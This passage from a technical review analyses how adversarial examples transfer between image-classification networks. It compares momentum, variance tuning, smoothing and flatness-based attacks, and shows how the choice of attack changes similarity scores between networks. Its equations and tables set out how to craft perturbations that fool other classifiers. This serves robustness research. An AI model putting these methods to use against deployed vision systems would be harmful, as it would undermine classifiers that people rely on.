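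Input resolution is harder to interpret. All 16 networks in clusters 4, 5 and 10 take images of 256×256 pixels, and only 2 of the other 53 do. When two networks needed different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the attacked image before giving it to the target. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it can weaken a finely patterned perturbation and lower the transfer rate even if the networks' decision boundaries are close. Some of the difference between these clusters and the rest may therefore come from resizing. Some may also come from similar training, since half of the networks in clusters 4 and 5 are custom designs by the library's author. Attacking the same networks at one common resolution, or resizing the attacked images for every pair, would help separate these explanations.

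### New seeds, new training and new designs

Hwang and colleagues also measured how much the score varies between networks of the same design. For both ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a transformer), they compared versions that differed in random seed, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), or the whole training regime. The training regimes included different ways of altering the training images and methods that learn without labels. The table gives the average scores, with the converted rates and the number of networks in brackets.

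| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%; 21 networks) | 4.21 (67%; 16 networks) |
| Hyperparameters | 4.05 (57%; 28 networks) | 4.22 (68%; 9 networks) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%; 22 networks) | 3.44 (31%; 7 networks) |

The average for the 69 different designs was 2.73, or 15%.

Changing only the random seed lowers the transfer rate from nearly 100% to a little under 70%. Changing the hyperparameters made almost no further difference for ViT-S, but Hwang and colleagues tried only the usual learning rate and weight decay or lower values, because training became unstable at higher values. For ResNet-50, they varied both settings from a tenth to five times the usual value, and the rate fell to 57%.

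The paper concludes that changing the design produces more variety than changing the training. The conclusion of an earlier version called the effect of training "minor" by comparison, but the published version omits that sentence. The table doesn't support such a strong claim. For ResNet-50, a new training regime cut the rate from 69% to 26%, a factor of 2.6. Going from there to the average of the 69 designs cuts it by only a further factor of 1.7.

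It is unclear how much of the drop to 15% comes from design, because the 69 networks also differ in seed and hyperparameters, and many differ in training regime, as Hwang and colleagues point out. If their training varied as much as that of the 22 versions of ResNet-50, design would account only for the last factor of 1.7. If their training differed only in the seed, design would account for the whole drop from 69% to 15%, a factor of 4.5. The effect of design is probably somewhere in between. Measuring it would require training many designs with the same method, and each design with many methods.

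Hwang and colleagues also used different rules to choose the networks for the two comparisons. They excluded distillation and extra data from the 69 networks of different designs, but the training regimes they compared on one design include distillation, learning without labels, and two ResNet-50s that used around a billion unlabelled images. The different designs were still less similar to each other than versions of one design with very different training, which makes their low average more impressive. But the clusters and the ranking of components come from networks with fairly conventional training, and might look different in a more varied set.

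Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found a different order among models whose training varied more. They assembled 82 models, mostly compared those with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, and counted the ordinary test images that only one model in a pair classified correctly. Such disagreements with a standard ResNet-50 were least common for models with new seeds, and increasingly common for those with new hyperparameters, architectures, training objectives and datasets, in that order.

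This doesn't directly contradict the SAT survey, because two networks can make different mistakes on ordinary photographs and still share adversarial examples. The category of new objectives also contained only two models. But the largest differences that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found came from models trained on other large datasets, and the survey's 69 models include none of that kind. So the finding that design matters most should be limited to networks trained on ImageNet alone until someone measures SAT on a broader set.

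*The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) gives the broader claim some support. It compares networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two networks' internal activations are on the same inputs. The transformers formed one close group, separate from the convolutional networks, even though some were trained on image labels, some on images alone, and some on images with text. However, all the convolutional networks were versions of ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, so the comparison covers only a narrow part of that family, and it isn't direct evidence about adversarial examples.

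The limit on accuracy also matters. Hwang and colleagues compared a fully trained CIFAR-10 network with earlier versions of itself. The version from epoch 0, the start of training, scored 2.84, or 17%, which is higher than the average for two accurate ImageNet networks of different designs. By epoch 20, the score was 4.46, or 86%. The datasets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 17% can hardly mean the same thing for a trained network and a barely trained one as it does for two trained networks. When accuracies differ a lot, the score also covers only the images that the weaker network gets right, which may be unusually easy.

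## How momentum and variance tuning raise transfer

SAT's transfer rates come from PGD, which uses only the source network's current gradient at each step. Two changes to how an attack computes its steps can more than double the transfer rate between the same two networks. MI-FGSM adds momentum by accumulating the gradients from earlier steps. VMI-FGSM also uses variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points.

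### Underfitting and overfitting the source

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared making an adversarial example to training a network. An attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool the source network, much as training adjusts a network's weights to fit the training data. Transferring to other networks then corresponds to generalising to test data.

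In these terms, one-step FGSM underfits because it assumes that the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. I-FGSM overfits when it follows small bumps in the source's loss to a local peak that other networks do not share. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM examples made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, became less and less likely to fool three other networks.

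More training data usually helps a network generalise, and attacking several source networks at once similarly helps adversarial examples transfer. MI-FGSM examples made on one other network fooled Inception-v3 54% to 70% of the time, and examples made on three others together fooled it 88% of the time. The analogy is loose, because test images normally come from the same distribution as the training images, whereas a target network may differ from the source in both design and training.

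Fitting an attack closely to the source model does not reduce transfer if the target model shares the details the attack fits. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared one-step attacks with five-step attacks on ImageNet.

| Source | Target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
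| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The extra steps raised transfer most between closely related networks, and lowered it only when the source was a VGG network and the target was not. So whether an attack has "overfitted" depends on the target, and much of what a plain iterative attack exploits in VGG-13 is also present in VGG-16.

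### Adding up past gradients

MI-FGSM starts with an accumulated gradient of g₀ = 0 and repeats two operations:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Raw gradients vary a lot in size between steps, and dividing by this norm gives them all the same total size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient from earlier steps to keep. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the normalized gradients so far. The step size is α = ε/T for an attack of T steps.

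Suppose an image has two pixels, μ is 1, and the first two normalised gradients are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.6). In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient is (0.2, 0.8) after the first step and (0.6, 0.2) after the second, so both pixels go up both times. I-FGSM would use only the signs of (0.4, −0.6) in the second step and move the second pixel back to its original value. If μ were 0.5, the accumulated gradient would be (0.5, −0.2), and MI-FGSM would also move the second pixel back. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2, and transfer peaked at around 1.

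They compared the three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. The table shows how often examples made on Inception-v3 fooled each network.

| Network tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
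| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The researchers also used each of the other three networks as the source. I-FGSM transferred less well than FGSM in ten of the twelve source-target pairs. MI-FGSM transferred better than both in all twelve, with transfer rates 1.8 to 3 times those of I-FGSM.

### Correcting each gradient with its neighbours

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, pointed out that momentum uses gradients only from the points that the attack has passed through. Their method, VMI-FGSM, also samples the area around those points. It starts with x₀ = x, sets the accumulated gradient g₀ and a correction v₀ to zero, and uses the same step size, α = ε/T. Each step then has four parts:

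1. Compute the source's gradient at the current point, ĝₜ = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y).
2. Add the correction left over from the previous step, normalise the result and add it to the accumulated gradient: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (ĝₜ + vₜ) / ‖ĝₜ + vₜ‖₁.
3. Pick N random points around xₜ and compute the average of their gradients, ḡₜ. The correction for the next step is vₜ₊₁ = ḡₜ − ĝₜ.
4. Move every pixel by α according to the sign of the accumulated gradient: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

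After T steps, x_T is the adversarial example. To pick each random point, the attack changes every pixel by a random amount between −β·ε and β·ε.

Wang and He call the correction the "gradient variance", but it is the difference between the average gradient over a neighbourhood and the gradient at one point. The name is misleading because a statistical variance measures spread and is never negative. If the gradient for a single pixel is 2 at the current point and 0 and 4 at two neighbouring points, the correction is zero, even though the neighbours' gradients have a variance of 4. If both neighbours had a gradient of 3, their variance would be zero but the correction would be 1. The correction is also unrelated to the loss variability V of Demontis and colleagues.

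Since vₜ = ḡₜ₋₁ − ĝₜ₋₁, the corrected gradient is

ĝₜ + vₜ = ḡₜ₋₁ + (ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁)

If the gradient changes little between steps, the term in brackets is small, and the corrected gradient is close to the average around the previous point. For example, suppose that one pixel's gradient was 0.9 at the previous point and averaged 0.5 around it, so the correction is −0.4. If the gradient at the new point is 0.8, the corrected value is 0.4, which is close to the 0.5 average. But if the new gradient is −0.3, the corrected value is −0.7, which is far from 0.5. The approximation is therefore worst where the gradient is noisiest. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues give a formula for VMI-FGSM that takes the correction from the current point instead, so ĝₜ cancels out and leaves exactly the local average.

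Wang and He used N = 20, β = 1.5, μ = 1 and ten steps, with ε = 16/255. The random points could therefore differ from the current one by up to 24/255 per pixel and lie outside the attack's budget, which is allowed because the attack uses only their gradients. Each step takes about 21 gradients (20 for the random points and one for the current point), so a full attack takes about 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. Transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 43.6% to 71.7%. Setting β = 0.2 already helped considerably, and increasing N beyond 20 added little.

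Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, compared momentum with variance tuning using 20 steps, four sources and 14 target networks. Variance tuning transferred better in 43 of the 54 pairs of different networks and worse in the other 11, ten of which had a DenseNet as the source.

Both methods now rank well below the strongest attacks. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled seven other ordinarily trained networks 20% of the time on average with I-FGSM, 34% with MI-FGSM and 55% with VMI-FGSM. The best attack that only changes how the gradient is computed, MEF, reached 87%. OPS, which averages over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, reached 96%. Several newer methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, which Wang and colleagues blame on researchers comparing their attacks with weak baselines.

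### Larger changes or steadier steps

Momentum might help simply because it makes larger changes to the image, a possibility Dong and colleagues mentioned. In the two-pixel example, with steps of 1.6/255, MI-FGSM has moved both pixels by 3.2/255 after two steps, while I-FGSM has moved only one that far. When the step size is ε/T, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget only if it never reverses direction. Larger changes may partly explain why MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM, but they cannot explain why it transfers better than FGSM, which moves almost every pixel by the full budget.

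Dong and colleagues preferred another explanation, that momentum keeps the attack moving in a stable direction and so carries it past poor local maxima. They found that the cosine similarity between successive changes to an image, averaged over 1,000 images, was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because with μ = 1 each accumulated gradient contains all the previous ones, so successive steps are bound to be similar. The result confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it doesn't show that this steadiness is why the attack transfers better.

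A more recent study changed the steps themselves. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that taking the sign of a gradient amounts to dividing each entry by its own current size. An entry of 0.001 therefore moves its pixel as far as an entry of 0.8, and the attack may never settle at a peak, even for simple loss functions with only one. Their alternative, AdaMI, divides each entry of the accumulated gradient by a running average of its past sizes:

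sₜ₊₁ = β · sₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(sₜ₊₁ + δ))

Here β sets how slowly the average changes, δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and Π is the same as in PGD. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges for convex problems and report that it transfers better. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof doesn't directly apply to these attacks.

The 2026 benchmark suggests that convergence has a modest effect on transfer. In that benchmark, AdaMSI-FGM, another momentum attack that replaces the sign step to fix the same problem, fooled the seven ordinary targets an average of 38% of the time, only about three percentage points more than MI-FGSM. Variance tuning, which keeps the sign step, added about 20 points.

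### A smoother loss

Wu and colleagues had a different explanation in 2018, three years before variance tuning. They argued that a trained network's gradient is very noisy, changing a lot between nearly identical images, and that this noise is specific to the network. Averaging the gradient over random changes to the image should remove much of the noise and leave the part that other networks share:

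G(x) = average of ∇ₓL(x + ξ, y) over random noise ξ

An idealised example shows how much averaging gradients could help. Suppose the source's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular noisy part of length 3, and the target's gradient points along the shared part. The cosine between the two gradients is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. If the noise is independent across 20 nearby points, averaging their gradients shrinks the noisy part to 3/√20, or 0.67, and raises the cosine to 0.83. Another 20 points would raise it only to 0.90, which fits Wang and He's finding that using more than 20 points adds little.

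Wu and colleagues measured this cosine on 5,000 images, using attacks from VGG-13 on VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 on VGG-13. The cosine increased steadily in both cases as more points were averaged. For one image, they also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small step in the averaged direction also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

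This explanation has the most direct support, because the first-order formula implies that a higher cosine should raise transfer. The gain from averaging does not come merely from more computation, since averaging also improved transfer when both attacks used 100 gradients. The plain attack took 100 steps with one gradient each, while the averaging attack took five steps with 20 gradients each. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, averaging raised the transfer rate from 50.1% to 80.6%. From VGG-19 to ResNet-34, it raised the rate from 27.6% to 60.7%.

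Wu and colleagues also compared momentum with averaging, and combined the two in an attack that closely resembles VMI-FGSM.

| Source | Target | Momentum | Averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 65.6% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 72.7% | 84.5% | 91.1% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 28.4% | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Averaging did better than momentum in these and the other three pairs tested, and combining the two always did best. Momentum also averages gradients, but only along the attack's path, so the two methods probably remove partly different noise. The two explanations also overlap, because a smoother loss makes the steps steadier. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that averaging over random noise limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point, and that stronger noise lowers this limit.

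Too much smoothing can reduce transfer. Wu and colleagues found that too little noise left the gradient rough, while too much made the average unrepresentative of the original image. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a similar trade-off when adversarial training makes the source network itself smoother. A little of this training smooths the loss quickly and reduces gradient similarity only slightly. With more, the smoothing levels off while the similarity keeps falling, and transfer gets worse.

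This is consistent with *TRS*, which uses smoothness as a defence, because *TRS* smooths the target as well as the source. Averaging the source's gradient leaves the target as vulnerable as before.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, also list MI-FGSM and variance tuning as attacks that represent the gradient-similarity theory. They criticise transfer research for relying on large perturbation budgets and recommend 4/255. The main experiments on momentum and averaging used 15/255 or 16/255, so it is less certain how much smoothing helps at smaller budgets.

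### Flatter peaks

The analogy with training suggests another explanation. Many researchers think a network generalises better if its training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Similarly, an adversarial example on a broad, high plateau of the source's loss may be more likely than one on a narrow peak to have a high loss on a target whose peaks are in slightly different places.

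Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures of flatness around an adversarial example x′. Both look at all points z within a distance r, and a low value means that the area is flat:

zeroth-order flatness = max over z of [L(x′, y) − L(z, y)]

first-order flatness = r · max over z of ‖∇L(z, y)‖

The first measures how far the loss can fall nearby, and the second measures how steep it can get. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks based on only one of these can stop in places that look flat but have a sharp drop close by, and that combining the two improves transfer. They acknowledge that concrete evidence for the link between transfer and generalisation was lacking, so they made examples on Inception-v3 with MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. They found that targets with a higher loss on these examples also made more mistakes, which follows almost directly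 from the definition of the loss.

Flatness helps transfer only if the loss is also high, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out. A region where the loss is 1 everywhere is perfectly flat, but inputs there do not fool any model. Following an averaged gradient accounts for both flatness and height because it increases the average loss of the neighbourhood. The attack will move towards a plateau with a loss of 7 rather than a narrow peak with a loss of 10 whose surroundings average 2. Smoothing the loss is therefore closely related to finding flat peaks, a connection that *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* also makes.

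Attacks designed to find flat peaks transfer very well. PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), fooled the seven ordinary targets in the 2026 benchmark an average of 76% of the time. MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), averaged 87%. Both papers acknowledge having no theory of why flatness should improve transfer. MEF also samples nearby points, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from flatness and how much from averaging.

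Fan and colleagues offered such a theory and concluded that flatness alone is not enough. They bounded the average squared difference between the target's and the source's loss on adversarial examples by the sum of three terms. These depend, respectively, on how much the two networks differ on the original images, the length of the source's gradient at the adversarial example, and the curvature there. A point can have zero slope and still be sharply curved, like the peak of sin(x²) near x = 1.25, where the second derivative is about −6.3.

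The theorem assumes a small perturbation, and its last two terms grow with the perturbation's squared length. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows a squared length of up to 593, so the bound is of little use for attacks of the usual size. The attack that Fan and colleagues derived from the theorem is better evidence. It penalises steep gradients at random points around the example, which also limits the curvature. Examples made with this attack on ResNet-50 fooled ViT in 93.5% of cases, compared with 54.8% for variance tuning and 43.1% for momentum.

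*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses a different bound to reach a compatible conclusion, that flatness improves transfer as long as the difference between source and target is controlled. In both theories, transfer depends on how similar the networks are and on where the attack ends up. An adversarial example in a flatter region of the loss can therefore transfer better even if the networks are no more alike.

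### Less interaction between pixels

A rival account focuses on interactions between the changes to different parts of an image. Two changes interact if their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. A perturbation that relies on many changes working together may depend on details of the source network that other networks lack. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) argues mathematically that momentum and gradient averaging both tend to reduce these interactions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the claim to almost all of the twelve methods it covers.

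Lower interaction could be a side effect of smoothing rather than the reason transfer improves. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM with a direct penalty on interactions did about as well as MI-FGSM alone. Momentum may already have removed most of the interactions that matter, but this result is not evidence that reducing them further helps.

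## How the choice of attack changes the similarity estimate

Variance tuning raised the transfer rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 by 28 percentage points, although neither network had changed. The rates with and without variance tuning can't both equal the pair's similarity, but both can be informative because a transfer rate can measure two different properties.

### Ordinary transfer and joint vulnerability

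One is ordinary transfer, T(A→B), the familiar rate at which an attack on network A also fools network B. The other is whether any perturbation within the budget fools both networks. For images x with labels y, this joint vulnerability is

J(A, B) = share of images for which some x′ within ε of x gives A(x′) ≠ y and B(x′) ≠ y

T depends on the attack and can differ between the two directions, whereas J depends only on the networks, the images and the budget. J is the same in both directions and never falls as the budget grows. However, nobody can calculate J for a large network. Djilani and colleagues point out that even finding the exact share of images on which a single network resists every allowed perturbation is intractable in general. But one example that fools both networks is enough to count that image toward J, so any attack gives a lower bound on J.

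Attacks that increase transfer move T closer to J. Suppose ten quite different changes to a picture of a cat would fool A, and three of them would also fool B. The picture counts toward J because at least one change fools both. A plain attack on A ends at whichever of the ten is easiest to reach on A, which may well be one of the seven that don't fool B. Momentum and gradient averaging steer the attack away from changes that rely on A's peculiarities, so it is more likely to end at one of the three. An attack that found a change that fools both models whenever one existed would give a transfer rate equal to J, without using B.

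With access to both networks, one can search directly for a single perturbation that fools both. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) did this in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* for a large vision transformer, ViT-L-16, and a large convolutional network from the Big Transfer (BiT) family, after measuring ordinary transfer between them. Because ordinary transfer depends on the attack, they tried FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack on every pair of networks and kept the highest transfer rate. Their joint attack follows a weighted sum of the two networks' gradients, with the transformer's gradient multiplied by its attention map.

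| Dataset | Made on ViT, fools BiT | Made on BiT, fools ViT | Average error rate under the joint attack | Images on which both must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 13.7% | 74.0% | at least 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 26.3% | 84.4% | at least 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 26.3% | 13.5% | 91.8% | at least 83.6% |

The last column follows from the average error rate. If two error rates average 91.8%, they add up to 183.6%, so both networks must be wrong on at least 83.6% of the images. On ImageNet, an ordinary attack on one network fooled the other about one time in five, but joint perturbations fooled both on more than four images in five. ImageNet also had the lowest ordinary transfer and the highest joint vulnerability of the three datasets, but its budget was about 16/255, compared with 8/255 for the other two, and a larger budget makes joint perturbations easier to find.

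### Which is the better meaning of similarity?

The main argument for joint vulnerability is that it is a property of the networks alone. A similarity score should not change with the number of attack steps, and when an attack narrowly misses B's weakness, the failure reflects the attack as much as B. Nakkiran's attack, which was built to avoid transfer, is an extreme case. Joint vulnerability is also closer to the geometric claim that people usually want to make, that near a given image both networks have a decision boundary and the regions beyond the two boundaries overlap.

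But the overlap may be tiny, because J would be 100% even if two networks shared only one weakness per image and had most of their weaknesses in different places. J also stops distinguishing between pairs as the budget grows. A budget of half the pixel range can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, which fools any accurate network on nearly every image. A high J may also reflect the task rather than the pair, since accurate models of a task may be bound to share some adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues argued for simple models.

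Ordinary transfer compares what each network is most sensitive to. This is a more demanding kind of similarity than joint vulnerability, and it varies more from pair to pair. It is probably more useful for ranking pairs, as long as the attack stays fixed. Joint vulnerability is the right quantity for claims about whether two networks share weaknesses, and a low transfer rate is poor evidence against it.

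Researchers reached opposite conclusions about transformers in 2021 partly because they used different attacks. Mahmood and colleagues used ordinary attacks and called transfer between families of networks "remarkably low". *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) describes an attack designed to transfer, which ignores the gradients of the attention units and changes only some patches of the image at each step. The attack transferred between transformers and convolutional networks well enough for the researchers to suggest that the two are "not as different as one might suspect". *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports both patterns in one set of experiments. Conventional attacks made on transformers transferred only moderately to convolutional networks, while an attack that treats a transformer's intermediate layers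 as an ensemble of classifiers transferred much better. These results are compatible because transformers and convolutional networks seem to share many weaknesses, even though their main weaknesses differ.

### Six pairs of networks under four attacks

Wang and He published transfer rates in both directions between four convolutional networks, which is enough to calculate how a symmetric score would change with the attack. The table averages the two directions for each pair, as SAT does before taking the logarithm. NI-FGSM is a momentum attack that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, and VNI-FGSM adds variance tuning. All four attacks used ten steps and a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images.

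| Pair | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 | 51.6% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 | 50.0% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.9% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101 | 48.7% | 51.5% | 69.1% | 71.5% |
| Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 | 46.9% | 53.5% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
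| Inception-v4 and ResNet-101 | 46.3% | 52.1% | 65.6% | 70.8% |

Switching from MI-FGSM to VMI-FGSM, which adds variance tuning, raises the transfer rate of every pair of models by 19 to 25 percentage points. For Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, the rate rises from 50% to 75%, which would raise their SAT score from 3.91 to 4.31. Variance tuning alone would therefore move two different architectures from well below to above 4.23, the average score in the SAT survey for two ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. The survey used PGD and half the perturbation budget, so its scores aren't comparable with these, but readers can't tell that if a score is quoted without its attack.

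The gap between the highest and lowest pair also widens, from about 5 points to about 9. On SAT's logarithmic scale it hardly widens, from 0.11 to 0.13, because all the rates are higher. The top two pairs also change places, so the model most similar to Inception-v3 is Inception-ResNet-v2 with MI-FGSM but Inception-v4 with VMI-FGSM. This swap is weak evidence of a real difference between the attacks, because with 1,000 images each average has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the leading pair is ahead by only 1.6 points in one case and 1.8 in the other.

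The transfer rates in the two directions also get closer, differing by an average of 12 points per pair under MI-FGSM and 7 under VMI-FGSM. We would expect this if boosted attacks come closer to measuring joint vulnerability, which is the same in both directions, although differences also tend to shrink as rates approach 100%.

The individual rates show a more worrying pattern. For every source, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 most often, followed by Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101, leaving out the source itself. Adding one number for the source and one for the target to the overall mean of 48.7% closely reproduces all twelve rates. Inception-v3 gets −5.5 as a source and +7.8 as a target, and ResNet-101 gets +2.5 and −6.7. For attacks from Inception-v3 on ResNet-101, this predicts 48.7 − 5.5 − 6.7 = 36.5%, and the measured rate was 35.7%. In the other direction, it predicts 59.0%,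 and the measured rate was 58.1%.

Under MI-FGSM, every rate is within 1.3 points of this kind of prediction, a difference within sampling error. Nearly all the variation in the table can therefore be explained by how well each network serves as a source and how easily it is fooled as a target, with almost nothing specific to a pair. Under VMI-FGSM, the largest discrepancy is 2.3 points. The pairs that do slightly better than predicted are Inception-v3 with Inception-v4, and Inception-ResNet-v2 with ResNet-101, two networks that both use residual connections. The networks in each pair are plausibly similar, but the excess is only about 1.7 points per pair.

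These four networks have a lot in common, so the pairs may not have differed much in similarity. In a more varied group, how often attacks transfer depends heavily on the pair. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks made on a ResNet-164 fooled a ResNet-56 83.6% of the time, but fooled four networks with transformer layers only 5% to 10% of the time. Attacks made on the BiT networks fooled the ResNet-56 less than 8% of the time, so it is not simply easy to fool.

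### Why scores can correlate and still disagree

Hwang and colleagues tested whether SAT depends on the attack. They picked eight of their 69 networks, including ViT-S, Swin-T and ResNet-101, and calculated SAT for all the pairs with PGD and again with other attacks. The scores from PGD and from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, had a correlation of 0.98. For Patch-Fool, an attack on transformers that they ran only from ViT-S to the other 68 networks, the correlation with PGD was 0.91.

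For MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, the paper shows scatter plots with a trend line and describes the results as similar, but gives no correlation coefficient. The strongest published correlation is between PGD and AutoAttack, where one would expect the least disagreement. Two of AutoAttack's components are improved versions of PGD, and it is designed to fool the source model as reliably as possible, whereas momentum and variance tuning are meant to improve transfer to other models.

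Even a perfect correlation would leave room for large changes. A correlation stays the same when all the scores in one set rise by a constant or are multiplied by a positive one. Suppose that three pairs have these transfer rates under a weak and a strong attack:

| Pair | Weak attack | Score | Strong attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.61 | 20% | 3.00 |
| Second | 10% | 2.30 | 40% | 3.69 |
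| Third | 20% | 3.00 | 80% | 4.38 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of exactly 1, although each pair's rate is four times as high under the strong attack. The most similar pair under the weak attack has the same score as the least similar pair under the strong one. The averages from Wang and He come close to this pattern. The correlation between MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM over the six pairs is 0.89, but the mean rises from 49% to 70%.

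The correlation supports the ranking of pairs and the clusters built on it, at least for pairs that are far apart. The eight networks come from six of the survey's ten clusters, and when pairs vary that much, a few large differences can produce a high correlation even if the order of close pairs is unreliable. The correlation doesn't support conclusions drawn from the level of a score. The survey measured 69% for new seeds and 15% for new designs using PGD at 8/255, and a stronger attack would probably narrow that gap because low rates have more room to rise.

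The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows how much such contrasts can change with the attack. Every row uses ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest values among the seven ordinary targets. The PI-FGSM attack spreads any excess in a pixel's change over the surrounding pixels.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT | Spread over seven targets |
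|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 29.0 points |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 43.4 points |
| PI-FGSM | 74.9% | 57.9% | 20.6% | 16.3% | 58.6 points |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 31.9% | 38.9 points |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 8.2 points |

Measured with I-FGSM, ResNet-50 is nearly five times as similar to VGG-16 as to ViT. The factor falls to 2.2 with VMI-FGSM and 1.1 with OPS. The four targets rank in the same order under every attack, so rankings alone would not show this change.

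PI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are about equally strong against Inception-v3, but they give different similarity estimates. Measured with VMI-FGSM, ResNet-50 is almost as similar to Swin, a transformer, as to Inception-v3, while with PI-FGSM it is nearly three times as similar to Inception-v3 as to Swin. This is probably because the attacks exploit different weaknesses. PI-FGSM's blocky perturbations may work better against convolutional targets than against transformers, though the benchmark doesn't test this. The shared traits that mattered most for transfer between deepfake detectors also depended on the attack. Rescaling the scores to correct for attack strength therefore won't always remove the differences between attacks.

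### Budgets and goals in a 2026 comparison

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues varied the attack, the budget and the goal while keeping an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 as the source. The targets were ordinary versions of ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network), Swin-B and ViT-B. They used 500 images that every network classified correctly. The table shows PGD, which transferred least of their seven attacks, and OPS, which transferred most.

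| Goal and budget | Attack | Success on the source | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | PGD | 100.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | OPS | 99.8% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | PGD | 100.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | OPS | 96.4% | 21.8% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | PGD | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
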